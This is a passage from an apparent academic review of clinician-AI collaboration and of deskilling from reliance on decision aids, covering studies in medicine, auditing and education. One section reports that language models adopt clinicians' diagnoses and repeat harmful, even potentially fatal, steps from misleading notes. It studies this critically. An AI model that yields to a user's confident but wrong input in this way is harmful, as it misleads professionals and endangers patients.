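Wu and colleagues also had AI models review or merge the output of other models, which improved the result only when a strong model had the final say. Models from different companies also did better together than one model reviewing its own work, presumably because they made different mistakes. If the same holds for teams of physicians and models, the usual arrangement, in which the physician has the final say over a higher-scoring model, will often lose some of the model's accuracy.

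### Results across many studies

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one side handed its work to the other.

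Two meta-analyses from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, cover language models. According to Bokov and colleagues, clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied with the model, type of case and study design, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Because the studies differed so much, their average is a poor guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

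The benefit may also depend on which cases the hospital sees. Huang and colleagues grouped their endocrinology cases by how rare the disease was. Without AI, the junior specialists' accuracy was least reliable for rare diseases, and AI assistance evened out their performance. They gained most from the system where they were furthest from matching it, contrary to what a theory of matched partners would predict.

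### When the model follows the clinician

A system that offers a second opinion is useful only if it forms that opinion independently. In Everett's trial, the system had instructions to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the answers influenced its output anyway. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the physician's first three diagnoses all appeared on the system's supposedly independent list. They did in 3% of cases when the system had not received the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had.

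*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first saw a case alone, then with notes from a simulated clinician. Some notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. Others left it out and contained plausible but harmful next steps.

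Expert notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from models repeating the diagnosis given in the notes. Misleading notes lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and did not fall for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that experts judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for that version of Gemini.

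When Lopez and colleagues had the simulated clinician argue with the models over several turns, some models changed their answers easily and others hardly at all. Neither kind is the colleague Arnold and Sutton wanted, because a model that adopts any view the user states confidently adds nothing to her judgment, and one that never changes its answer cannot use what she knows.

A clinician risks mistaking a system that repeats her own diagnosis for an independent second opinion, because agreement looks the same on her screen in both cases. Suppose a case has two possible diagnoses, she is right 75% of the time, and an independent system is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, she will be right in about 96% of the cases where they agree. If the system repeats her diagnosis, they will always agree, and she will still be right only 75% of the time.

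This reverses technological dominance, since the user controls the system's output without knowing it. Lopez's clinicians were simulated, so the experiments do not show how often real physicians would act on output that repeats their own opinion. The experiments do complicate the usual advice to form an opinion before consulting the system. Following that advice protects the physician's independence, but the model's output is independent only if she keeps her opinion out of the prompt.

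### A system that outperforms the expert

In most of these trials, physicians did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. This could happen even if the physicians were not unusually bad at using advice. The table below assumes a physician who is right 75% of the time and can tell good advice from bad as well as the dermatologists could. She switches to the system's answer in 64% of the cases where only the system is right, and keeps her own in 65% of the cases where only she is right. The table also assumes that her errors are independent of the system's and that she keeps any answer they share.

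| Percentage of cases | System as good as she is | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56.25 | 67.5 |
| Only the system right | 18.75 | 22.5 |
| Only the physician right | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| Both wrong | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Physician alone | 75 | 75 |
| System alone | 75 | 90 |
| Physician with system | 80.4 | 86.8 |

When the expert works with a system as accurate as she is, she does better than either would alone, as in the best case of proposition 6. With the stronger system, her score improves more than twice as much but is still lower than if she had copied the system's answers. Because the stronger system makes few errors, she has few to correct and many chances to overrule it wrongly. Even if she never gave up a correct answer of her own, she would have to accept more than two thirds of the system's corrections of her errors to beat it.

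The figures are close to the scores in Everett's trial, although those scores measured the quality of reasoning, not just whether answers were right or wrong. In practice, people and models also tend to fail on some of the same hard cases, which would reduce the gain in both columns.

TTD does not clearly account for the second column. The physician and the system do not match, so proposition 5 applies, which is a warning about users who know too little to judge the advice. That would put an experienced physician in the same position as a novice. But the trials do not show such physicians deciding worse with the system than without it. Their decisions are poor only compared with the system's own, and Arnold and Sutton had no reason to make that comparison.

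A defender of the theory could reply that the models are not really better than the physicians. In a written case, someone has already questioned and examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Everett and colleagues note that this work is central to diagnosis and that their trial's design assumed it was already done. A physician who scores below a model on written cases may do as well or better with a confused patient who gives three versions of the same symptom. This is a strong objection to replacing physicians on the evidence of these trials. It applies less to the final step of a decision, when the facts are in the record and the physician has to weigh her conclusion against the model's.

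A better fix would replace the match in expertise with two other conditions. The user must know or notice things that the system misses, and she must be able to recognise when this matters. Users who match the system's expertise often meet the first condition, but less expert users can too. The generalists in the NOHARM trial scored below the model but still had useful recommendations to add. The insolvency specialist who knows about the new rent can improve the system's forecast even if the system is better at forecasting than she is.

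This version would also explain why detection systems work so well even though they aren't really colleagues, since a doctor can quickly check what they mark. It also implies that an expert who has no information the system lacks and cannot spot its errors lowers accuracy on average by staying involved, whereas Arnold and Sutton assumed that an expert's involvement improves the decision. The case for keeping such an expert involved depends on failures that have not happened yet and on whether she would still have the skill to deal with them.

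## How experienced people lose skills they no longer use

An expert can correct a system's rare failures only if she can still do the work without it. Proposition 7 predicts that continued use of a decision aid will weaken that ability, and TTD2 describes how this might happen to someone who was once good at the task.

### How a skill layoff develops

Skill loss begins when a system lets an expert hand over a task. For example, a senior auditor may use a system to help estimate clients' losses on unpaid invoices. In a quiet month, she makes her own estimate and compares it with the system's. In the busy season, she accepts the system's figures for the simple clients. Nothing goes wrong, so the next year she also accepts them for clients whose payment records she would once have read closely.

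She has entered a skill layoff, which tends to lengthen. An estimate that used to take her ten minutes now takes forty because she is out of practice, so handing over the task saves more time than before. After a few years, she may have forgotten which signs of a failing customer to look for. Sutton and colleagues expect that by then she will face much the same risks as a novice.

Very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones. For experts to become about as easily misled as novices, time away from the work would have to wipe out most of that advantage. But someone who has forgotten a procedure may still sense that a figure is implausible, and she can probably relearn the work faster than a novice could learn it.

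The role of time pressure is also uncertain. Time pressure did not make Shaw and Nave's participants follow wrong answers more often, but they were not experts with a backlog of work, and a single session cannot show whether a habit of handing over tasks grows from one busy season to the next.

Losing a skill can be harmless. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out, drivers of automatic cars can forget how to change gear with little consequence, and keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning useful ones. The loss matters when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand, or when they must take over if the system fails.

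### What a study has to measure

To show that experts have lost a skill, researchers have to measure the experts' unaided performance before they start using the system and again afterwards. Measuring performance with the system is not enough, because the system may be making up for the lost skill.

Some research on deskilling is about work that comes to require less skill, rather than people who lose skills. Crowston and Bolici (2025) use the word this way in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*. One of their examples is a chatbot that helped customer service agents resolve 14% more issues per hour. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while experienced ones gained little. Crowston and Bolici count this as deskilling because an agent no longer has to be as skilled to perform well. But the experienced agents may have remained just as capable of working without the chatbot.

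A before-and-after measurement also needs a comparison group that did not use the system in the same period. Without one, a change in the difficulty of the work can look like a change in skill. The study must last long enough for participants to get out of practice. Researchers should also record how much unaided work participants still do, because an expert who uses the system for half her cases still practices on the other half.

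Small losses of skill are hard to detect. Suppose doctors find a growth in 28% of examinations. By the standard formula, researchers need about 800 examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. They need about 3,400 to detect a fall to 25%. They actually need more than the formula gives, because examinations by the same doctor are not independent.

Even a well-measured drop in performance may reflect less care rather than lost ability. A doctor used to assistance may look less carefully on a day without it, although she could perform as well as before if she tried. This would hurt patients just as much, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a lost skill requires retraining.

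### Pilots and automatic flight

Airlines faced this problem well before hospitals did. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite Oliver and colleagues (2017), who linked fatal crashes to pilots' loss of skill and inability to respond when automatic systems failed. Medical researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying skills.

Crashes are poor evidence of how common skill loss is, because investigators study the flights on which the crew failed to recover. A crew may also fail because they were startled or had never trained for the emergency. Still, pilots come close to a skill layoff, a period without practice, because automatic systems can control an aircraft for most of a flight. An endoscopist using AI, by contrast, still steers the instrument and watches the screen throughout the examination, so she keeps practising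 most of her job.

### The accounting firm that withdrew its software

The 2023 case study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describes something much closer to a complete break from using a skill, at a Northern European accounting firm they call AccComp. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenues of about €130 million. One of its units kept the books of other organisations, including energy companies with many fixed assets, such as equipment and buildings.

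Fixed assets lose value over time, and accountants have to record this loss, called depreciation. This is difficult in AccComp's country because the rules for company accounts and for tax differ substantially. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In the first year, the client might write off €10,000 in its accounts but deduct €25,000 on its tax return, and someone has to track the €15,000 difference. Over many years and many assets, uncorrected differences can add up to a large mismatch that is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on filling in the tax forms, so accountants learn mainly from experience.

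For seven years, AccComp used a program that automated this work. It then replaced the program with a less automated one to simplify its IT systems. The accountants' workload rose, and they found they had forgotten how to do the work by hand. One described being unsure how to do it. The firm had to rebuild the skill through laborious learning on the job.

The researchers came across this by accident in November 2016, when three experienced accountants they were interviewing about automation in general said they were struggling. By September 2020, the researchers had returned several times and held 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at AccComp, two people from the software's supplier and an official of the national association of accounting firms. The official said that in principle every accountant should be able to handle depreciation, so the skill was not obsolete.

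### How reliance hid the loss

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a feedback model based on a pattern that management writers call "shifting the burden". A problem has a quick remedy and a more fundamental one. The quick remedy relieves the symptoms, so people neglect the fundamental one until they can no longer use it, which makes them need the quick remedy even more. The researchers' example is someone who treats tiredness with coffee instead of sleep. At AccComp, the quick remedy was the software, and the fundamental one was the accountants' own competence.

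In the model, growing reliance on automation makes both the workers and the organisation complacent. Complacency then weakens mindfulness, which here means alertness and attention to detail. People pay less attention to what the system is doing, put less effort into maintaining their own competence, and assess the output less carefully. One accountant said that people with automation don't really start to "contemplate the deep origin of things".

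These losses can reinforce each other. An accountant who stops working through the depreciation figures gets out of practice and becomes less able to judge the next set, so accepting them becomes the sensible choice. Her manager sees accounts that arrive on time and look correct, and has no reason to pay for training.

The loss can therefore stay hidden from both the accountant and the firm. As long as the software works, an accountant who could find an error and one who couldn't may produce identical accounts. If the software makes a mistake, the accountant who has lost the skill may not notice it, so the firm may not discover the loss even then. At AccComp, the withdrawal of the software exposed the problem.

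The case shows that an organisation can lose a skill it still needs, but it is weaker evidence of how much skill individuals lost. Nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the researchers relied on what people remembered. The accountants also had to learn a new system while their workload was growing, which would have been difficult even with their old skills intact. Some people with fixed-asset duties had been at the firm for five years or less and had joined after the software was introduced, so they may never have learned to do the work by hand.

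The researchers later checked their model with professional accountants. This can show that practitioners find the explanation plausible, but not that complacency caused the loss of skill. Much of what happened would also fit a simpler explanation, that people forget what they do not practise. Complacency better explains why nobody acted before it was too late.

### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

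Colonoscopy allows a more direct test, because clinics routinely record how often each doctor finds an adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that installed polyp-detection software in November and December 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

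The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation so the endoscopists could get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

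The average number of advanced adenomas found, the kind more likely to turn into cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors found cancer in six examinations before and eight after. They may therefore have become worse mainly at finding less dangerous growths, although these numbers are too small to rule out a meaningful change in how often they found dangerous ones.

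### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

On 1 January 2022, soon after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed. For 37% of the unaided examinations, the researchers did not know why the patient had come.

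Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group contained more men and more sedated patients, which would normally raise the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62 in the earlier group, and younger patients have fewer adenomas.

The results with AI also raise doubts about whether the doctors lost skill. In the months after installation, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, about three percentage points more than without it but about three fewer than before installation. If the doctors had lost some skill, the software may have made up for only part of the loss. But detection would also have been lower, both with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

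Budzyń and colleagues also infer from the same figures that trials comparing colonoscopy with and without AI may exaggerate AI's benefit if doctors in the unaided group perform worse because they use AI at other times. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before. She also points out that Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. A shorter inspection could lower detection without any loss of skill.

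The fall in detection was very uneven. At the centre with the highest starting rate, detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at the centre with the lowest it barely changed, from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male endoscopists. The change among the men was small enough to be due to chance. If several of the women worked at the centre with the highest starting rate, the drop among women and the drop at that centre may be the same drop.

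### Too little time for a layoff

The doctors' exposure to AI was also short. The 734 AI-assisted examinations in the analysis average about 39 per endoscopist, although that count excludes screening examinations and the first 100 examinations at each centre. The doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic examinations without AI. It would be surprising if people with decades of experience lost a well-practised skill in a few months while still using it regularly.

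A change in effort or attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without assistance. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when polyp-detection software was running. If that habit carried over to days without the software, doctors could miss more adenomas even though they still knew how to find them.

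Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different reading in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They propose that doctors reallocate their skills, searching less for polyps and paying more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This could make sense while the software is on. When it is off, only the doctor is searching for polyps, so the patient is still worse off unless she returns to her earlier approach. The study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else.

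Budzyń and colleagues wrote in reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. Sánchez also treats it as an early signal. His literature search, updated in August 2026, found no other direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI, although a larger study had appeared in June.

### Norwegian endoscopists after AI was gone

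*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven were less experienced. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

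The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp she judged to be five millimetres or larger. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of growth. The table compares the Polish results with those for the experienced Norwegian doctors.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
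| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided work after exposure | On days between AI-assisted days | After the clinic had removed AI |
| AI-assisted examinations per doctor | About 39 | About 181 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Unaided detection after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio, unaided after against before | 0.69 | 0.93 |
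| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, unaided detection changed by only about one percentage point. Three of them found polyps in a smaller share of examinations after using AI than before, and three in a larger share. Pedersen and colleagues also found no significant change among the less experienced doctors, for whom the separate question is whether they acquire the skill at all.

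The Norwegian doctors had far more AI-assisted practice than the Polish ones, which makes the absence of a clear decline more reassuring. But the experienced doctors did not find more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to its marks and kept searching as they always had. If so, they never relied on it enough to lose any skill, and we can infer little from the result about doctors who do come to depend on AI.

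### What the two results rule out

In terms of detection rates, the Polish confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to between about 17% and 26%. This rules out an unchanged rate only if the adjusted comparison accounted for the differences between the patients. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

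An odds ratio of 0.8, or a fall of about four points, lies within both studies' confidence intervals. If the two measures are treated as equivalent, the difference between the odds ratios is not quite statistically significant (p is about 0.07). It would therefore be wrong to say that one study found deskilling and the other disproved it. With about 1,050 examinations in each phase, the Norwegian comparison had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall among experienced doctors.

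The measures are not equivalent, however. The Norwegian one ignores polyps smaller than five millimetres, which are easy to overlook and make up much of the extra polyps that detection software finds. A doctor could start missing tiny adenomas without any change in her Norwegian score. This would fit the Polish finding that doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas. The Norwegian measure also depends on the doctor's own estimate of size, which varies considerably between doctors.

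Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors could expect AI to return within days, so they may have kept the habits they had developed with it, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone and could readjust. Averaging results over the whole phase without AI might then hide a short-lived decline. Researchers could check this by looking separately at the first few dozen examinations after the removal. A decline that disappears within those examinations is probably a change in attention, not the loss of skill that TTD2 predicts after a long layoff.

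Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. In Poland, screening ended at the same time as the software arrived. In Norway, 61% of experienced doctors' patients came because of symptoms before AI and 68% after it, and the odds ratio of 0.93 is not adjusted for such differences. Doctors may also improve with practice during a study, which would hide a loss caused by AI.

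### Longer follow-up and a better trial

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also lacked a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. As Pedersen and colleagues summarise it, unaided detection did not decline after clinics introduced AI, and doctors who already found many adenomas learned faster than before. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents the result as reassuring. Three years is long enough for a gradual loss to appear, but doctors could also improve in that time for reasons unrelated to AI, so the study cannot show whether AI made the improvement larger or smaller.

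Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in random order. A simpler option would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have everyone work without it for a few months. A change in screening policy could not explain any difference between the groups in those months, because it would affect both. Researchers could also record inspection times and see whether any gap between the groups closes within weeks.

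Such a trial would have to be large, since detecting even a three-point difference requires thousands of unaided examinations. It would also have to withhold AI from some patients, which is hard to justify if doctors believe the software helps them find adenomas. As more clinics adopt it, researchers will find fewer experienced endoscopists who have never used it.

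## How beginners fail to learn what the system does for them

A doctor who starts her career with polyp-detection software may never learn to spot polyps without it. Proposition 7 covers this kind of deskilling as well as the loss of skill among experts. Failure to learn is easier to study, because researchers can teach beginners something new with or without a system and test them hours or weeks later.

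### How expertise forms

According to Sutton and colleagues, expertise is mainly knowledge of how the parts of a field relate to each other. People build it by working through cases. With each case, they may remember which signs occurred together and which response worked. When a later case shows the same pattern, they recognise it and recall the response, often without reasoning it out.

Suppose a trainee auditor examines the unpaid invoices of a furniture maker. One customer paid later each month while placing larger and larger orders, and then went bankrupt. A year later, she sees a food wholesaler's customer paying later and ordering more in the same way. If she remembers the first case as a problem with furniture shops, rather than as late payment combined with growing orders, it won't lead her to question whether the wholesaler's customer will pay. Beginners tend to remember surface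 features like the type of shop, so they may need several cases before they notice what the cases have in common.

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, describe the same process using ACT-R, a theory of learning by the psychologist John Anderson. A learner starts with declarative knowledge, which is the facts, rules and examples she can put into words. At first, solving a problem takes a lot of effort because she has to compare it with examples she remembers. As she tries, fails and gets feedback, she forms procedural knowledge, which links a condition directly to an action, so she can follow a rule without having to recall it.

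If this is right, a system can keep a beginner from becoming skilled even though she still knows the rules, because she never has to apply them herself.

### How a system can get in the way

The trainee's firm might give her software that estimates the loss on unpaid invoices. She enters the data and sees only a percentage. She doesn't see what pattern the software found in the data or how it got from that pattern to the percentage.

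The firm may also split up the task. One person uploads the invoices, the software sorts them, a model estimates the loss, and a colleague in another office reviews the exceptions. Sutton and colleagues call this a "distributed knowledge environment", in which no single person or machine holds all the knowledge the task requires. The person who sees the late payments may never see the growing orders, so she can't connect the two. Sutton and colleagues ask how anyone there becomes an expert in the whole task.

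Finally, firms reward completed files. Their systems are built to produce work efficiently, and staff have little reason to learn more than the current file requires. People can learn from a job without trying to, but Sutton and colleagues think this becomes less likely as the work gets more complex. They therefore predict that the more a system lets beginners concentrate purely on production, the poorer their knowledge will be.

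None of this is unique to AI. Firms gave juniors fragments of larger tasks long before they had software to do the rest. A system could also speed up learning if it let a junior see two hundred clients in the time she used to spend on fifty. TTD2 allows for this, since it predicts that beginners learn better from systems that show them how the facts of a case fit together.

An example that Sutton and colleagues (2018) take from *The New York Times* shows the beginner's problem. A travel agent who was teaching an AI system to do her job took comfort in what she had learned in thirty years of experience. She knew, for instance, how to book breakfast at Disney World before the park opened, so that parents could photograph their children at the castle before the crowds arrived. A new agent would have to learn such things while the system handled most of the bookings.

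### Better work is not the same as learning

Better work with a system does not show that a beginner has learned anything. As with experts, researchers need to test beginners without the system and include a comparison group.

The comparison group matters even more for beginners than for experts, because beginners should be improving. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the less experienced doctors detected about as many polyps on their own after using AI as before. That result would be good news for experts, but for beginners it could mean that they missed the improvement that ordinary practice would have brought.

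The timing of the test also matters. People who have just worked through a problem may still remember the answer, even if they will have forgotten it a month later. A test without the system also favours those who practised without it, because they are used to working that way. Some of their advantage may disappear once the others have had an hour to adjust.

### Trainees with a knowledge system

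McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008), in *Use of knowledge management systems*, ran one of the few accounting experiments that tested participants some time after training. As Sutton and colleagues describe it, one group of novices in management accounting learned with a computer system that gave them easy access to information, while another group searched through printed materials. The group with the system did better on projects during the training. Several weeks later, when neither group had any materials, the group that had used the system had retained significantly less and performed worse.

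Both groups had reference materials during training and differed mainly in how much effort it took to find things in them. The result therefore suggests that searching was itself useful practice. A trainee who searches a manual for the right rule reads other rules on the way and has to decide which one applies.

Accounts of this experiment differ on what the trainees failed to learn. Bauer and colleagues say the system did not impede declarative knowledge, but led people to develop different knowledge. Sutton and colleagues report a loss of knowledge without this qualification. Arnold and Sutton, two of the three researchers who ran the experiment, knew it well but also had a theory that predicted the loss. The accounts would be partly compatible if the trainees remembered the rules about equally well but differed in how well they could use them.

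### Auditors from three firms

*Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008) compared auditors from three major international firms whose systems gave different amounts of support. The auditors had about six years' experience on average, so the results could reflect what happens over the first years of a career, which an experiment of a few weeks cannot show. The auditors had to list the main business risks common to clients in an industry they knew, without using their firm's system.

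Dowling and colleagues found that auditors who normally used a system that gave little support listed more of the relevant risks. This fits proposition 7, but the researchers called the study exploratory, and there are good reasons to be careful with it.

The most serious problem is that nobody assigned the auditors to their systems at random. Everyone in a firm used that firm's system, so the comparison cannot separate the system's effect from other differences between the firms, such as hiring, training and clients. Testing more auditors from the same three firms would not solve this. A firm might also have chosen a system with more support because its staff needed it.

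The test also measured what auditors could list from memory. An auditor who leaves a risk off her list may still recognise it in a client's accounts. The researchers did not know what the auditors could do at the start of their careers, so some auditors may have learned the risks and then forgotten them.

It is also unclear which feature of the systems was responsible. Dowling and colleagues classified the systems by how much support they gave, while Sutton and colleagues describe them as differing in restrictiveness. A system can offer plenty of advice and still let the user work in any order. If the advice causes the problem, giving auditors more freedom will not fix it.

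*Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) reports that a similar study by Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared auditors from two firms, one with much more formalised procedures than the other. They did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formalised firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. This is slight evidence that the firm had not merely hired weaker people, who might have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were so easy that almost anyone could do them. However, the study still compared only two firms.

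### What junior auditors thought they knew

Axelsen (2012), in *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge*, asked auditors directly and found strong support in qualitative evidence that they knew less when the system did more of the routine and time-consuming work, when they depended on it more, and when they had used it for longer. In a later dissertation, senior auditors told Axelsen that juniors knew less than earlier ones had. Senior staff in many professions say this about juniors, with or without software, so their accounts are weak evidence unless someone tests the juniors.

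Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, studied a system that one of the four largest accounting firms introduced in response to stricter regulation. They analysed the firm's internal documents and interviewed its auditors, who generally viewed the system positively. According to Sutton and colleagues, juniors believed they were better auditors than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily. More experienced colleagues doubted the juniors could do the work without the system.

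Sutton and colleagues conclude that the juniors misjudged their own knowledge. They may be right, but showing this would require comparing the juniors' beliefs with how they performed without the system. Interviews can show only that juniors and seniors disagreed. The juniors may also have meant that they did better audits with the system, which could well be true.

By contrast, the junior auditors in Stensjö (2020), who used data analysis tools built into their firms' systems, admitted that they did not really know what they were doing when they completed automated tasks. Sutton and colleagues cite both studies to support their concerns about deskilling. But TTD2 also predicts that novices will overestimate what they know, and Stensjö's juniors seem to have been well aware of what they didn't understand. That awareness could help, since someone who knows she doesn't understand a procedure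 can ask a colleague to explain it.

### A hidden pattern in an investment game

Bauer and colleagues tested whether people learn less when a machine-learning model makes predictions for them. They recruited 291 people in Britain in October 2021 and randomly assigned 149 to work with a model at first and 142 to work without one.

Participants played an investment game in which they repeatedly chose between a risky asset and a safe one. The risky asset paid more if the market was high and nothing if it was low. Before each choice, participants saw the opinions of four fictitious experts, whose reliability depended on a hidden economic situation. The first expert was right 80% of the time in good conditions and 50% in bad ones, and the second expert's rates were the reverse. Participants saw whether the market had been high or low after each choice, and learned about the economic situation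 after every five choices. They could therefore work out which experts to trust and when, which is close to the kind of structural pattern that TTD2 describes.

The first group also saw predictions from a model that was right about 85% of the time. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers removed the model without warning. They had told everyone that there would be another part and that learning the pattern would benefit them.

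| Share of choices that earned the most | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the model in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Group that never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The model improved people's choices by 11.5 percentage points while they had it. Without it, they then did 3.2 points worse than people who had worked alone. Their score in the second half was close to the other group's score in the first half, as if they were only starting to learn the pattern. Those who had trusted the predictions most blindly did worst once the model was gone, but they may also have differed from others in ways that affect how well they learn.

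The random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the comparison of audit firms. The effect was small, however, and there was little improvement to lose, since people who practised alone improved by only 4.9 points from the first half to the second. The simple test that Bauer and colleagues report for the 3.2-point difference also seems to treat every choice as independent, although each person made thirty choices in each half, so the result is less certain than it looks.

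The experiment took about half an hour, so it provides little evidence about what people would remember weeks later. It also cannot show whether the first group would have caught up with more practice. The model gave only predictions, so beginners might learn more from a system that includes explanations.

### School mathematics with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested language models with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Others used a version instructed to withhold the answer and give hints that teachers had helped prepare. A third group had only their books and notes. All three groups then took an exam without help.

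| Compared with students who had only books and notes | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students who practiced with the ordinary chatbot solved many more problems than those with books, but then did worse on the exam. They did not think they had learned less, and a teacher going by the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that they had learned more.

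The tutoring version shows that a language model need not harm learning, and that its design matters. Students using this version more than doubled their practice scores, but it did not clearly improve their exam results. Because the exam came soon after the practice, the experiment does not show whether the differences would have grown or faded over a school year.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

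Professionals might use AI more sensibly than teenagers, because they know why they need the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers who knew Python, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

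The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI system writes. The AI group finished the tasks slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out their causes. This fits ACT-R, in which people build skill from failed attempts and feedback, and McCall's experiment, in which the group that had to search harder remembered more. However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and a programmer who uses the library every day for a month may learn it anyway.

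### Six months of ChatGPT on a German campus

A study that follows people for months could show whether such effects last. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also answered four mathematics problems, ranging from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest, where participants were also much more confident than their answers justified.

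Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in working with AI is shifting from producing solutions to checking them. They may be right, but the survey does not show that anyone's skills declined. Accuracy fell as the problems got harder, as it would on almost any test, not from one survey to the next. Participants could also use ChatGPT on the problems, so their scores do not measure what they could do alone.

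The survey could not have measured a decline reliably in any case. It had 21 participants in the first round, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some people dropped out and others joined, so a change between rounds may reflect who answered. Daily use, for example, rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, but they were not all the same people. The first three accuracy figures fit a group of 21 and the last fits a group of 23, so the respondents may not all be the same there either. The study had no comparison group without AI, and Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests. They describe it as a pilot and say that causal claims would require randomised trials.

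### When users did learn

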